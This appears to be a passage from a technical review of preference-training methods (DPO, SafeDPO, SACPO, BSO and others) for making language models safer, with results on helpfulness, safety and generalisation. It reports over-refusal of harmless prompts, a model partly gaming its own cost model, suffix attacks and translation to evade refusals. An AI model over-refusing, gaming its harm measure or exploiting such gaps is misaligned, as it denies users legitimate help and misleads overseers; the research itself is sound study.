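On the team's own test, scored out of 3, DPO raised the writing score from 2.469 to 2.593 and lowered the knowledge score from 2.218 to 2.123. Li, Zhang and colleagues conclude that preference training helps most where people can tell a better answer from a worse one but can't list the right answers. The test had no safety category, so it didn't measure what the refusal pairs achieved. The report appeared in July 2026 but compares the model with others from 2024 and earlier, so the recipe may not represent current practice.

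According to its 2024 report, Meta trained Llama 3 with several rounds of SFT and DPO, with beta again at 0.1 and an added SFT term. Annotators marked how much better the preferred answer was, and Meta discarded pairs whose answers were too similar. Its safety pairs included both adversarial prompts and borderline harmless ones. Meta found that pairs worked particularly well when the two answers were very different in an embedding space, where texts with similar meanings have similar vectors. This fits Razin and colleagues' results.

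Microsoft's report on Phi-3, a family of small models, describes a "break-fix" cycle. The company trained the models on safety data with SFT and DPO, had a red team look for failures, made new data to address them, and repeated the process. The preference pairs therefore targeted weaknesses found in the models, including any that the previous round had missed.

A beta of 0.1 is common in these recipes, but it is not a safe default for every setup. When Arif and colleagues raised it from 0.1 to 0.3, toxicity fell from about 0.24 to 0.12 and perplexity rose from 10.8 to 13.2. In theory, a higher beta should keep the model closer to the reference model, but here it moved further away. This may be because they trained a short prefix for a fixed number of steps, while the theory describes a fully trained model.

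### What a pair leaves out

A preference pair ranks two answers without recording whether either is acceptable. If one answer is a vague burglary plan and the other a detailed one, it is reasonable to prefer the vague plan, but DPO then pushes up its probability as it would for a refusal. The acceptability filter catches such pairs only if the scorer labels the vague plan as harmful.

A preference pair also doesn't record how severe a violation is. Suppose the rejected answer is a rude remark in one pair and instructions for a bomb in another. At the start of training, the DPO loss gives both pairs the same weight. Meta's annotators recorded how strongly they preferred an answer, but the standard DPO loss doesn't use those ratings, though developers can use them to decide which pairs to keep. A developer who wants to treat the bomb instructions as worse must repeat that pair, give it extra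 weight or change the loss.

A preference pair also doesn't contain the reason for the preference. The refusal in the virus example differs from a harmful answer in length, tone and vocabulary as well as safety, and the loss falls if the model learns any of these differences. Adding an explanation of the danger to the preferred answer gives the model more words to favour, but doesn't mark them as the reason. More varied pairs can rule out some wrong lessons. For example, if some preferred answers are long and others short, length no longer predicts which answer is preferred. Changing a single detail of the prompt, such as whether the tool exists, and reversing the preference makes the preference depend on that detail. But the developer has to anticipate the wrong lesson, and the friend who became sociable and outgoing regardless of the prompt shows how easy it is to miss one.

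## How can safety be given priority over helpfulness?

Developers can give safety priority by labelling helpfulness and harm separately, then training the model to be as helpful as possible within a limit on harm. Constrained DPO, SACPO, SafeDPO and BSO do this without reinforcement learning. Some weigh harm against helpfulness, so training can still favour a harmful answer if it is helpful enough, while SafeDPO treats every harmful answer as forbidden. None of them guarantees that a trained model will never give a harmful answer.

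### When the more helpful answer is the harmful one

Suppose a user asks for a burglary plan, and one answer is a usable plan while the other is a refusal. An annotator asked to pick the more helpful answer can reasonably pick the plan, and DPO will then make the plan more likely. An annotator asked to pick the safer answer will pick the refusal, but safety is little help in choosing between two bread recipes. If annotators are asked to pick the better answer, each of them decides how much harm to accept for a given amount of help, and the label doesn't record that decision.

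*SafeDPO* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compares training on helpfulness labels with training on safety labels, using PKU-SafeRLHF-30K, a dataset with about 27,000 training pairs. Each pair is labelled for which answer is more helpful, which is safer, and whether each one is safe. After SFT on Alpaca-7B, an early instruction-following model, 45% of the model's answers to the test prompts were safe according to a cost model, a network trained to score harm. DPO on the helpfulness labels reduced this to 38%, while DPO on the safety labels raised it to 76% but barely improved helpfulness over the SFT model.

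Annotators also need a definition of "helpful." In one prompt, a frustrated pet owner asks how to abuse the animal without anyone noticing. One answer explains how, and the other suggests healthier ways to calm down. Kim and colleagues told their own annotators to label the first answer helpful but harmful, and the second unhelpful but harmless. In the dataset, answers like the second are often labeled both safe and helpful. When such answers count as helpful, helpfulness and safety conflict in fewer pairs.

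### A limit on expected harm

The usual formulation comes from Safe RLHF, which Dai and colleagues introduced in 2023. It gives each answer a reward $r(x,y)$ for helpfulness and a cost $c(x,y)$ for harm. The cost is positive for harmful answers and negative for safe ones. The problem is then

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathbb{D}_{\text{KL}}\big[\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}\big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}\big[c(x,y)\big] \le C_{\text{limit}}$$

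The first part is the ordinary RLHF objective. The averages run over prompts from a dataset and the model's answers to them. To solve the problem, researchers move the limit into the objective with a Lagrange multiplier $\lambda \ge 0$, which replaces the reward with $r - \lambda c$. The multiplier sets how heavily harm counts against an answer. If $\lambda$ is 0.4, an answer with one more unit of cost needs 0.4 more units of reward to be equally good. The correct $\lambda$ is zero if the most helpful model already meets the limit. Otherwise, it is the value at which the average cost equals the limit.

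For any fixed price, the best model has the same form as in the derivation of DPO:

$$\pi^*_\lambda(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\Big(\tfrac{1}{\beta}\big(r(x,y) - \lambda\, c(x,y)\big)\Big)$$

Safe RLHF finds this model with reinforcement learning, using separate reward and cost models and adjusting $\lambda$ during training. The formula suggests that DPO could replace the reinforcement learning.

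A stricter version of the problem requires $c(x,y) \le 0$ for every answer the model can give, not just on average. This is equivalent to an infinite penalty on violations, and it is the only version in which safety always comes first. With a finite penalty, enough extra reward can outweigh any particular violation.

### Adjusting the price with Constrained DPO

Liu, Zheng and Sun (2024), in *Enhancing LLM Safety via Constrained Direct Preference Optimization*, merge the two preferences into one. They start with a trained reward model and a trained cost model and choose a value of $\lambda$. They score both answers in each pair by $r - \lambda c$ and use the Bradley-Terry model to draw a new preference from the two scores. After ordinary DPO on the relabelled pairs, they estimate the average cost of the trained model's answers and adjust the price:

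$$\lambda \leftarrow \lambda + \eta\,\big(\mathbb{E}[c(x,y)] - C_{\text{limit}}\big)$$

Here $\eta$ is a step size. The penalty on harm increases if the model is too harmful on average and decreases if it is safer than the limit requires. Each change to the penalty requires new labels and another DPO run.

As a made-up example of how the labels change, suppose the burglary plan has a reward of 3 and a cost of 5, and the refusal has a reward of 1 and a cost of −5.

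| Price $\lambda$ | Plan's combined score | Refusal's combined score | Chance that the plan is labelled as preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 1 | 88% |
| 0.1 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 73% |
| 0.4 | 1 | 3 | 12% |
| 1 | −2 | 6 | 0.03% |

Liu and colleagues tested the method on Llama-2-7B with a cost limit of zero. They sampled five answers to each of 2,000 prompts and scored them with learned reward and cost models. Beaver-v1 is a model trained with Safe RLHF.

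| Model | Average reward | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 1.78 | 10.63 |
| DPO | 6.16 | 12.45 |
| Beaver-v1 | 0.39 | −11.64 |
| Constrained DPO, $\lambda = 1$ | 2.90 | −9.47 |
| Constrained DPO, $\lambda = 0.4$ | 4.26 | −0.58 |

Liu and colleagues judge the model with $\lambda = 0.4$ best because it has the highest reward of the models that meet the cost limit. But the costs of its individual answers varied widely, with a reported spread of 16.70 around an average of −0.58. If the costs roughly follow a bell curve, close to half of the answers had a positive cost and so counted as harmful (49% if the spread is a standard deviation, 44% if it is a variance). The model still meets the limit because very safe answers offset the harmful ones in the average.

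The paper calls this a safety guarantee. Its proof shows that DPO on the relabelled pairs finds the best model for a given penalty on harm, provided the new dataset is large enough and fits the combined preferences perfectly. Even then, the guarantee covers only the average harmfulness of the model's responses.

### Helpfulness first, then safety

Wachi, Tran and colleagues (2024), in *Stepwise Alignment for Constrained Language Model Policy Optimization*, avoid merging the labels. Their method, SACPO, relies on a simple property of exponentials, $\exp(a+b) = \exp(a)\exp(b)$. Write $g$ for a safety score that is higher for safer answers, so that it plays the role of $-c$. The best model for a given price is then

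$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_r(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\Big(\tfrac{\lambda}{\beta}\, g(x,y)\Big)$$

where $\pi_r$ is the best model for helpfulness alone. This is the solution behind DPO again, with $\pi_r$ as the reference model, $g$ as the reward, and $\beta/\lambda$ in place of beta. So a developer can run DPO on helpfulness pairs, freeze the result as the new reference model, and run DPO again on safety pairs with the loss

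$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{safety}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\!\left(\frac{\beta}{\lambda}\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_r(y_w \mid x)} - \frac{\beta}{\lambda}\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_r(y_l \mid x)}\right)\right]$$

In this second run, $y_w$ is the safer answer. If beta was 0.1 in the first run and is 0.01 in the second, the weight on harm is 10. SACPO needs no reward or cost model, and the two datasets can have entirely different prompts.

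The size of the penalty for unsafe responses still has to be chosen. Wachi and colleagues found that adjusting it repeatedly during training was slow and noisy, so they trained models with several different penalties and compared them. They also propose a shortcut, P-SACPO, which trains one model with a deliberately excessive penalty and averages its weights with those of the helpful model. Averaging the two models' log-probabilities would give exactly the best model for an intermediate penalty. Averaging weights only approximates this, but it requires no further training.

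"Stepwise Alignment for Constrained Language Model Policy Optimization" tested SACPO on Alpaca-7B with GPT-4 as the judge, using 129 ordinary prompts for helpfulness and 83 adversarial ones for safety. The researchers kept the two sets apart because they had noticed that judges overrate the helpfulness of safe models on harmful prompts. SACPO beat the SFT model more often than Safe RLHF did, on both helpfulness and safety. In theory it doesn't matter whether the model is trained for helpfulness or safety first, and the results were mostly similar either way. However, at a $\beta/\lambda$ of 0.01, training for safety first gave noticeably different results, which the researchers could not fully explain.

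The paper also bounds how far the trained model $\hat\pi$ can fall short of a required average safety $b$:

$$\big[b - G(\hat\pi)\big]_+ \le \alpha\, \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}\Big[U_g(x,y)\, \exp\!\big(\tfrac{2}{\beta}\,\Gamma(x,y)\big)\Big]$$

$G(\hat\pi)$ is the model's true average safety. $U_g$ is larger for answers that the safety data covers poorly, $\Gamma$ combines the uncertainty about helpfulness, safety and the price, and $\alpha$ is a constant. The proof assumes that some model, such as a very cautious one, can meet the limit with a margin, that both true scores are linear functions of known features, and that $\hat\pi$ meets the limit on the estimated safety score. The exponential makes the bound weak in practice. With a beta of 0.1, a $\Gamma$ of 0.5 multiplies the possible shortfall by about 22,000.

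### Letting the safe answer win

SafeDPO addresses the strict version of the problem, in which the model should give no harmful answers. In theory, this means giving every harmful answer a reward of minus infinity, so that a safe answer always ranks above a harmful one, however helpful the harmful one is. Kim and colleagues show that a developer can produce the same effect by editing the dataset. The pairs of answers are initially ranked by helpfulness, and each answer has a label $h$, which is 1 if the answer is harmful and 0 if it is safe.

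| More helpful answer | Less helpful answer | Treatment of the pair |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | Safe or harmful | Keep the order |
| Harmful | Safe | Swap, so that the safe answer wins |
| Harmful | Harmful | Discard |

The loss is the DPO loss on the edited pairs with one extra term:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SafeDPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\, m_\theta - (h_l - h_w)\,\Delta\big)\big]$$

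The setting $\Delta$ is an offset that the paper calls a safety margin. It applies only when a safe answer is preferred over a harmful one, so it has no effect when both answers are safe.

Partway through training on the earlier burglary pair, the refusal's log-probability has risen from −20 to −18, and the plan's has fallen from −12 to −16. Under the helpfulness label, the plan is the winner, with a margin of −6. At a beta of 0.1, the loss is 1.04, and DPO pushes the plan's probability back up. SafeDPO swaps the two responses because the winner is harmful and the loser is safe. The refusal then has a margin of +6, and the loss is 0.44 without the offset $\Delta$. With $\Delta$ set to 10, the value used in the main experiments, the loss is 9.4.

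The offset also keeps the updates large. The weight on this pair is almost 1, whereas without the offset it would already have fallen from 0.5 to 0.35. With the offset, the weight won't fall to 0.5 until the margin reaches 100. The refusal becomes more likely than the plan at a margin of 8, so training keeps pushing the two apart long after the model favours the refusal.

Kim and colleagues prove that the offset doesn't change the optimum, because the ideal margin for such a pair is already infinite. In their experiments, SafeDPO was about as safe as Safe RLHF with no offset, and a very large offset of 50 made the model less helpful. They conclude that reordering the pairs matters most and that the offset alone adds little. This is partly inconsistent with their own results, in which adding an offset of 10 to DPO on the safety labels raised the share of safe answers from 77% to 94%, close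 to SafeDPO's 97%, and also increased helpfulness.

The ideal SafeDPO model provably gives harmful answers zero probability if rewards are bounded and if, for every prompt, the reference model gives safe answers at least some minimum total probability, however small. The second assumption is easy to meet but not very reassuring, since the Brazilian model that DPO failed to teach to refuse plausibly met it. No ordinary language model can reach the ideal, because none gives any answer a probability of exactly zero.

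### Safety as a ratio to match

Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *BSO*, derive a family of losses from a finite penalty. Bregman Safety Optimization (BSO) subtracts a fixed amount $C$ from the reward of any harmful answer. Let $s$ be 1 for a harmful answer and 0 for a safe one, and let $p$ be the probability that people find $y_w$ more helpful than $y_l$. For the best model, the margin of $y_w$ over $y_l$ satisfies

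$$\beta\, m^* = \log \frac{p}{1-p} - C\,(s_w - s_l)$$

If four people in five find a burglary plan more helpful than a refusal, the log-odds of preferring the plan are 1.39. Dividing by a beta of 0.1 gives the plan an ideal margin over the refusal of about +14. Subtracting a penalty of 5 from the log-odds before dividing changes the margin to about −36.

To train towards this target, BSO compares a ratio from the data with a ratio from the model:

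$$R_{\text{data}} = \frac{1-p}{p}, \qquad R_\theta = \exp\!\big(-\beta\, m_\theta - C\,(s_w - s_l)\big)$$

The model is optimal when the two are equal for every pair. BSO measures their difference with a Bregman divergence, a kind of distance defined by a convex function $h$. The unknown $p$ drops out of the calculation, which leaves a loss that a developer can compute from recorded preferences:

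$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{BSO}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\big[h'(R_\theta)\,R_\theta - h(R_\theta) - h'(R_\theta^{-1})\big]$$

With a logistic $h$, this becomes $\log(1 + R_\theta)$, which is the SafeDPO loss with $C$ as the offset. BSO therefore gives a reason for a term that, according to Nguyen and colleagues, SafeDPO added as a heuristic.

The BSO paper recommends a different $h$, which puts more weight on pairs where a safe answer beats a harmful one. In SafeDPO, the weight on a pair never exceeds 1. In BSO, it is $(R_\theta^{1+a} + R_\theta^{-a})/4$, where $a$ controls how fast the weight grows. With the paper's settings of $C = 30$ and $a = 0.2$, a pair where a safe answer beats a harmful one has a weight of about $10^{15}$ at the start of training, compared with 0.5 for a pair of two safe answers. The paper's training setup caps the size of each update, so one such safe-harmful pair could determine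 almost the whole update for its batch.

Nguyen and colleagues prove that minimising the loss gives the best model for the chosen penalty if the network can represent any distribution and the data covers every possible answer. Because very large penalties made training unstable, in practice they keep the penalty $C$ moderate and swap and discard pairs as SafeDPO does, which they present as a stand-in for a very large penalty. The proof applies to the original pairs, not the edited ones.

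### How the methods compare

Kim and colleagues published exact figures for three of the approaches on about 800 test prompts. The safety columns give the share of answers judged safe. The reward model's helpfulness scores are scaled so that the SFT model gets 0 and DPO on helpfulness labels gets 10, while GPT-4 rates helpfulness from 1 to 10. The last column gives over-refusal on the 250 harmless prompts in XSTest, as judged by GPT-5.1.

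| Training | Safe, cost model | Safe, GPT-4 | Helpful, reward model | Helpful, GPT-4 | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 45.5% | 53.0% | 0 | 4.25 | Not reported |
| DPO, helpfulness labels | 37.6% | 43.4% | 10 | 4.32 | 0% |
| DPO, safety labels | 75.7% | 83.8% | 0.52 | 6.69 | 4.0% |
| DPO, pairs with safe winners only | 49.8% | 58.7% | 9.08 | 5.43 | 0.4% |
| Safe RLHF | 89.0% | 96.6% | 4.23 | 7.68 | 3.2% |
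| SACPO | 89.6% | 96.1% | 2.80 | 7.59 | 2.4% |
| P-SACPO | 85.5% | 94.1% | 3.88 | 7.69 | 1.2% |
| SafeDPO | 96.9% | 100% | 4.61 | 8.14 | 12.4% |

SafeDPO was the safest method, but it also refused harmless prompts by far the most often. Safe RLHF took about 25 times as long to train, including its reward and cost models. The fourth row shows why SafeDPO swaps pairs with a harmful winner instead of deleting them. Deletion raised safety only slightly above the SFT model's level, presumably because it removed the examples that could have taught the model to prefer a safe answer over a more helpful harmful one.

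The judges' helpfulness ratings differ. GPT-4 scored the model trained on helpfulness labels barely above the SFT model, because GPT-4 tends to rate harmful answers as unhelpful. To remove this effect, Kim and colleagues had GPT-5.1 compare only pairs in which both answers were safe. GPT-5.1 preferred SafeDPO's answer to Safe RLHF's 60% of the time and to SACPO's 74%. The comparison with SACPO isn't quite even, because Kim and colleagues used the published SACPO models but trained SafeDPO themselves, after an extra round of SFT on the dataset.

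GPT-4's perfect safety score for SafeDPO should also be treated with some caution, because the cost model flagged 25 of SafeDPO's answers as harmful. In a separate test with 100 questions, five human annotators labelled 94.3% of SafeDPO's answers safe, compared with 93.2% for Safe RLHF and 43% for SFT. They found about half of the answers from SafeDPO and Safe RLHF helpful, compared with 87% of those from SFT. By their ratings, SafeDPO performed almost the same as the more complicated Safe RLHF, and both gave much less direct help than SFT.

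In a newer comparison from May 2026, Nguyen and colleagues tested Safe RLHF, SACPO, SafeDPO and BSO on Qwen2.5-0.5B and Llama-3.2-3B, with the same dataset. BSO had the best combination of helpfulness and safety on both models according to learned reward and cost models, and evaluation by DeepSeek-V4 gave the same result for Llama. BSO's lead was smaller on Llama. The researchers tuned BSO's settings on the same benchmark, and both scores collapsed when they raised $a$ from 0.2 to 0.6 or higher. They didn't test over-refusal, where SafeDPO was weakest, so it is too early to say that BSO has a better trade-off.

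*Suan* reports a test of SafeDPO by researchers who did not develop it. On eight pretrained models that had undergone SFT, SafeDPO gave few harmful answers but refused more harmless prompts and wrote lower-quality answers. Plain DPO had similar strengths and weaknesses. In Kim and colleagues' experiments, plain DPO's safety depended heavily on which label ranked the pairs, so the pairs in *Suan* probably already favoured safe answers. The preferred answers also lost a lot of probability under SafeDPO, which may be related to how long the offset keeps affecting training. The comparison somewhat favours the study's own method, because the researchers tuned it but left the others at their published settings.

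### What the limit applies to

The safety constraint in Constrained DPO and SACPO only has to hold on average over prompts like those in the dataset, so a model can meet it while giving dangerous answers to a few prompts.

The limit also applies to a measure of harm, either a cost model's score or an annotator's label. When Kim and colleagues scored Safe RLHF with reward and cost models nearly identical to those it had trained against, it looked far better than every other method on both average scores. This advantage disappeared under independent judges. The model had partly learned to score well on its own cost model, so a limit on that score is a less reliable limit on actual harm. SafeDPO doesn't train against a cost model, but if annotators label a harmful answer safe, its rule can make that answer the preferred one.

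DPO adds another condition. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proves that DPO and RLHF are equivalent only if the best model under the RLHF objective prefers the answers that people prefer. Otherwise, the DPO loss can fall while the model still favours the rejected answer, as in the burglary example. Constrained DPO and SACPO could have this problem if the penalty for harm is low. An infinite penalty rules it out for pairs of one safe and one harmful answer, but only at an optimum that training never reaches.

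*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes two later methods that strengthen the limit itself. HC-RLHF requires the model to meet the limit with high statistical confidence. RAD constrains the whole distribution of costs, so a low average isn't enough if some responses have very high costs. Both address the weakness that Constrained DPO's results reveal, but they still depend on an accurate cost measure and on future prompts resembling the ones used to check the limit.

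## Does the training carry over to new kinds of harmful request and new languages?

Training a model on harmful requests from one dataset usually makes it safer on requests from other datasets, but the improvement varies widely. After plain DPO, models in recent studies still gave harmful answers to between about 2% and 65% of the prompts in a benchmark they had not trained on. There is far less evidence on whether the training carries over to languages missing from the safety data.

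Researchers use "generalisation" for three kinds of test, which differ in how far the prompts are from the training data. The nearest test uses held-out prompts, which researchers set aside from the dataset before training. They are new to the model but share the source, topics and style of the training prompts. An out-of-distribution test uses another safety benchmark, which changes the source and often the phrasing and the mix of harms. A test in a new language can keep the topic while changing every word. For example, if the training data includes "How do I break into a house?", a held-out prompt might be "How do I get past a burglar alarm?", a prompt from another benchmark might be "Write a manual for burglars", and a language test might use the original question in Arabic.

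### Held-out prompts and other benchmarks

Janiak, Moska and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods*, compared several training methods at the two nearer distances. They took LLaMA-7B after SFT on general instructions and trained it further on general preference data and safety data from PKU-SafeRLHF. They tested the resulting models on held-out PKU-SafeRLHF prompts and on harmful prompts from two other datasets, BeaverTails and DataAdvisor.

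Besides DPO and PPO, the comparison included KTO, which learns from single answers labelled good or bad, and ORPO, which adds a preference term to the SFT loss and needs no reference model. It also included best-of-16 sampling, which draws 16 answers from the SFT model and returns the one PPO's reward model scores highest. The table gives harmful response rates.

| Method | Held-out prompts | BeaverTails | DataAdvisor |
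|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 17.4% | 57.9% | 91.4% |
| Best of 16 | 13.3% | 54.0% | 88.1% |
| ORPO | 7.4% | 39.0% | 50.1% |
| KTO | 4.5% | 31.2% | 37.1% |
| PPO | 6.1% | 18.0% | 0.4% |
| DPO | 1.9% | 12.6% | 2.6% |

DPO and PPO held up much better than SFT, but this is not a fair test of SFT because the SFT model had seen no safety data. Comparing DPO, PPO, KTO and ORPO is more informative because all four used the same mixture of general and safety data. KTO was less than three points behind DPO on held-out prompts but more than 34 points behind on DataAdvisor. A developer who tested only on held-out prompts would have had little reason to prefer either method.

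Best-of-16 sampling used the same reward model as PPO but gave harmful answers to 88.1% of DataAdvisor prompts, compared with 0.4% for PPO. The SFT model probably produced so few refusals that the 16 samples seldom included one. If so, the reward model's scoring carried over to the new prompts, but it led to safer answers only when used for training.

Held-out results can also miss large differences between versions of DPO. Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, measured how often a trained model gave the safe answer in a held-out pair a higher log-probability than the unsafe one. On any one model, five versions of DPO scored within about three points of each other, but their average harmful response rates on three other benchmarks differed by as much as 25 points.

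The random seed also mattered more on the other benchmarks than on the held-out data. When Kumar and colleagues ran plain DPO on Qwen3-8B three times, the standard deviation was 0.2 points for held-out accuracy and 10.3 points for the harmful response rate on AdvBench, a benchmark of harmful instructions. Models that are about equally good at ranking two given answers can evidently differ a lot in what they write themselves, so a single training run is weak evidence about behavior on unfamiliar prompts.

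### How much modified versions of DPO help

Several groups have changed DPO so that the safety training carries over better. In *CompassDPO*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) argue that a few pairs with wrong labels or very high losses can dominate a training step. After the first 30% of training, their method mixes in the loss for the reversed label on pairs where the model ranks the rejected response well above the chosen one. It also limits the influence of the pairs with the highest losses. They trained on PKU-SafeRLHF and tested on held-out prompts and four other benchmarks.

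Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Safety Alignment via Balanced Direct Preference Optimization*, blame overfitting, which means learning details of the training data that don't help elsewhere. They measure how much the prompt $x$ reduces the model's uncertainty about an answer $y$:

$$I(x,y) = H(y) - H(y \mid x)$$

Here $H$ is the average uncertainty per token, first without the prompt and then with it. If the model scores one answer in a pair much higher than the other, Balanced DPO gives the higher-scoring answer less weight in the loss:

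$$\lambda_w = \frac{2\,I(x,y_l)^{\alpha}}{I(x,y_w)^{\alpha}+I(x,y_l)^{\alpha}}, \qquad \lambda_l = 2 - \lambda_w$$

If a refusal scores twice as high as the harmful answer and $\alpha$ is 1.5, the value the researchers chose, the refusal gets a weight of 0.52 and the harmful answer 1.48. Training then mostly makes the harmful answer less likely. The researchers also trained on PKU-SafeRLHF, but tested only on other benchmarks.

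Kumar and colleagues kept the DPO loss and changed the order of the training pairs. For each prompt, they had the untrained model write its own answer $\hat{y}$ and compared that answer with the safe and unsafe ones in the pair:

$$m = \cos(e_{\hat{y}}, e_{y_w}) - \cos(e_{\hat{y}}, e_{y_l})$$

The vectors $e$ are embeddings of the answers, and $\cos$ measures how closely two of them point in the same direction. A high score means the model already tends to answer safely, so the pair is easy. Training runs from easy to hard in three stages, and after each stage the current model becomes the new reference model.

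The table gives each method's harmful response rate on benchmarks outside the training data. The figures for Zhao and colleagues are 100% minus the share of safe answers they report.

| Study and model | Before training | Plain DPO | Modified DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu, Yang and colleagues, Llama-3-8B | 46.3% | 22.9% | 2.0% |
| Liu, Yang and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B | 23.0% | 14.4% | 0.6% |
| Zhao and colleagues, Qwen2-7B-Instruct | 19.5% | 16.0% | 8.0% |
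| Zhao and colleagues, Mistral-7B-Instruct | 52.9% | 29.7% | 26.5% |
| Zhao and colleagues, Vicuna-7B | 32.5% | 21.2% | 14.4% |
| Kumar and colleagues, Llama-3-8B | 92.2% | 22.2% | 13.9% |
| Kumar and colleagues, Qwen3-8B | 88.7% | 38.1% | 13.3% |
| Kumar and colleagues, Yi-1.5-9B | 73.9% | 10.3% | 2.6% |

The three methods can't be ranked from these rows, because the studies used different benchmarks, judges and starting models. Liu, Yang and colleagues started from pretrained models, while Zhao and colleagues started from models already tuned to follow instructions. Kumar and colleagues used chat models whose built-in refusals other people had removed. None of these studies tested SFT on refusals followed by DPO.

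Plain DPO reduced the rate in every row, and each modification reduced it further. Across Kumar and colleagues' three models, the rate averaged 23.5% with plain DPO and 9.9% with the new ordering, a drop of 13.6 points. Most of the gain seems to come from introducing harder pairs gradually, which by itself lowered the rate by 9.7 points. Training in three stages, with a new reference model for each stage but the pairs shuffled within it, lowered the rate by about 4.5 points.

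Despite its large gain, CompassDPO hardly improved on the best of the older methods for noisy preference labels on Llama-3-8B. It reached 1.95%, compared with 2.1% for Dr.DPO and 4.0% for rDPO.

In that study, models trained with plain DPO gave harmful answers only slightly more often on prompts from other benchmarks than on held-out prompts, so transfer was not the main problem there either. Averaged across the two judges, the rates were 22.9% and 20.5% for Llama-3-8B, and 14.4% and 13.9% for Qwen2.5-7B. CompassDPO lowered both rates by similar amounts, so it seems to have improved what the models learned from the data in the first place.

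Zhao and colleagues offer some evidence of overfitting, but it is weak. They split their data into pairs with large and small differences in $I$ and ran plain DPO on each half. The half with large differences produced bigger margins during training but slightly worse safety afterwards. For Mistral, the gap was 1.3 points on StrongREJECT, the benchmark in the table, and 4 points on the harmful prompts in XSTest. Without a test on held-out prompts, the experiment can't show that the models did well on prompts similar to the training data and badly on less similar ones.

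Plain DPO can also make a model less safe on an unfamiliar test. After DPO, Mistral resisted 65% of attacks that add a string of odd characters to a harmful request, down from 77%, even though it had become much safer on StrongREJECT.

### Imitating the safer of two bad answers

In the CompassDPO experiments, SFT on the preferred answers surprisingly raised the average harmful response rate on the four outside benchmarks, from 46.3% to 64.0% for Llama-3-8B and from 23.0% to 62.4% for Qwen2.5-7B.

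The likely explanation is the dataset. Kumar and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini check the preferred answers in a version of PKU-SafeRLHF, and it judged 82.2% of them unsafe. The dataset's labels mark the safer of two answers, which may still be harmful. For example, one person asks how to hide a licence plate to take free petrol, and the preferred answer gives advice on hiding it. A model that imitates such answers learns to comply with harmful requests. DPO on the safety labels still reduced harmful answers, presumably because the model learned from the difference between the two answers.

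Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset had the reverse problem. GPT-4o-mini judged 87.2% of the rejected answers safe, because annotators often rejected answers for being unhelpful. Kumar and colleagues kept only pairs with a safe preferred answer and an unsafe rejected one, which left 10,931 of the original 92,840 pairs. A poor result for SFT on one of these unfiltered datasets therefore doesn't show that SFT on good refusals would fail on new prompts.

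### Kinds of harm that are rare in training

A new benchmark may cover familiar harms in different words, so a good result on it doesn't prove that the model can handle new kinds of harm. Kumar and colleagues therefore sorted their training and test prompts into categories of harm. The categories that each made up less than 5% of the training prompts accounted for 39% of the test prompts. With plain DPO, the model gave harmful answers to 29.7% of the test prompts in these rarer categories and 16.5% of those in the more common ones. With the easy-to-hard ordering, the rates were 7.5% and 4.4%.

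| Category | Share of training prompts | Harmful response rate, plain DPO | Harmful response rate, easy-to-hard ordering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illegal activity | 26.1% | 21.6% | 2.6% |
| Privacy violation | 10.0% | 9.8% | 5.3% |
| Fraud and deception | 2.5% | 36.2% | 4.5% |
| Malware and cyberattacks | 2.1% | 24.2% | 3.8% |
| Political campaigning | 1.7% | 43.5% | 15.0% |
| Unqualified professional advice | 1.3% | 42.3% | 18.7% |
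| Child sexual abuse | 0.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

How rare a category was in training explains only part of the pattern. The models never gave a harmful answer about child sexual abuse, the rarest category, but often gave one about illegal activity, one of the most common. How obvious the harm is may matter more. A request for campaign material or medical advice can look ordinary, and people disagree about whether a model should decline it.

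The training data contained a few prompts from these categories. Malware made up 2.1% of the training prompts, or about 150 pairs per model. Bianchi and colleagues reduced harmful answers across many topics with as few as 100 safety examples, so 150 pairs on malware alone may count as direct training. A stricter test would remove every malware prompt from the training data before evaluating the model on malware.

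Kumar and colleagues also checked how different the test prompts looked from the training prompts. They trained a simple classifier to tell the two sets apart and measured its AUC, the chance that it correctly ranks a random pair with one prompt from each set. The classifier told them apart easily, scoring between 0.964 and 0.998 on the three benchmarks, where guessing would score 0.5. But it could have relied on phrasing, such as whether a prompt is a question or a command, so the scores don't show that the harms were new.

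Aakanksha, Ahmadian and colleagues (2024), in *The Multilingual Alignment Prism*, came closer to leaving a kind of harm out of training altogether. Native speakers wrote harmful prompts and labelled each one global or local. A global harm, such as a question about how to kill oneself, is recognisable anywhere. Recognising a local harm requires knowledge of a culture, as with a question about why the Badjao, an indigenous group in the Philippines, should not get an education.

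The researchers trained Aya 23 8B, a multilingual model from Cohere, on safety data covering only global harms, only local harms, or both. The table gives harmful response rates after SFT and DPO, as judged by GPT-4, for the training mixture of 15% safety data and 85% general data. The rates before training are calculated from the reductions the researchers reported.

| Safety data | Local harms | Global harms |
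|---|---|---|
| Before training | About 26% | About 36% |
| Global harms only | 10.7% | 12.2% |
| Local harms only | 7.6% | 8.0% |
| Both | 10.6% | 12.9% |

Training on global harms carried over well to local ones. A prompt about the Badjao may name a group absent from the training data, but the hatred it expresses is similar to hatred found there. It is less clear why training on local harms alone worked best for both kinds. Aakanksha and colleagues see this as a sign that the model learns something common to both, but that would not explain why adding global examples made the results worse. It is too early to advise developers to leave global harms out of the training data.

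### Training in one language and testing in another

Aakanksha and colleagues cite earlier studies in which models gave more unsafe answers outside English, and more unsafe or irrelevant answers in languages with little training text. People can exploit this by translating a request that the model would refuse in English.

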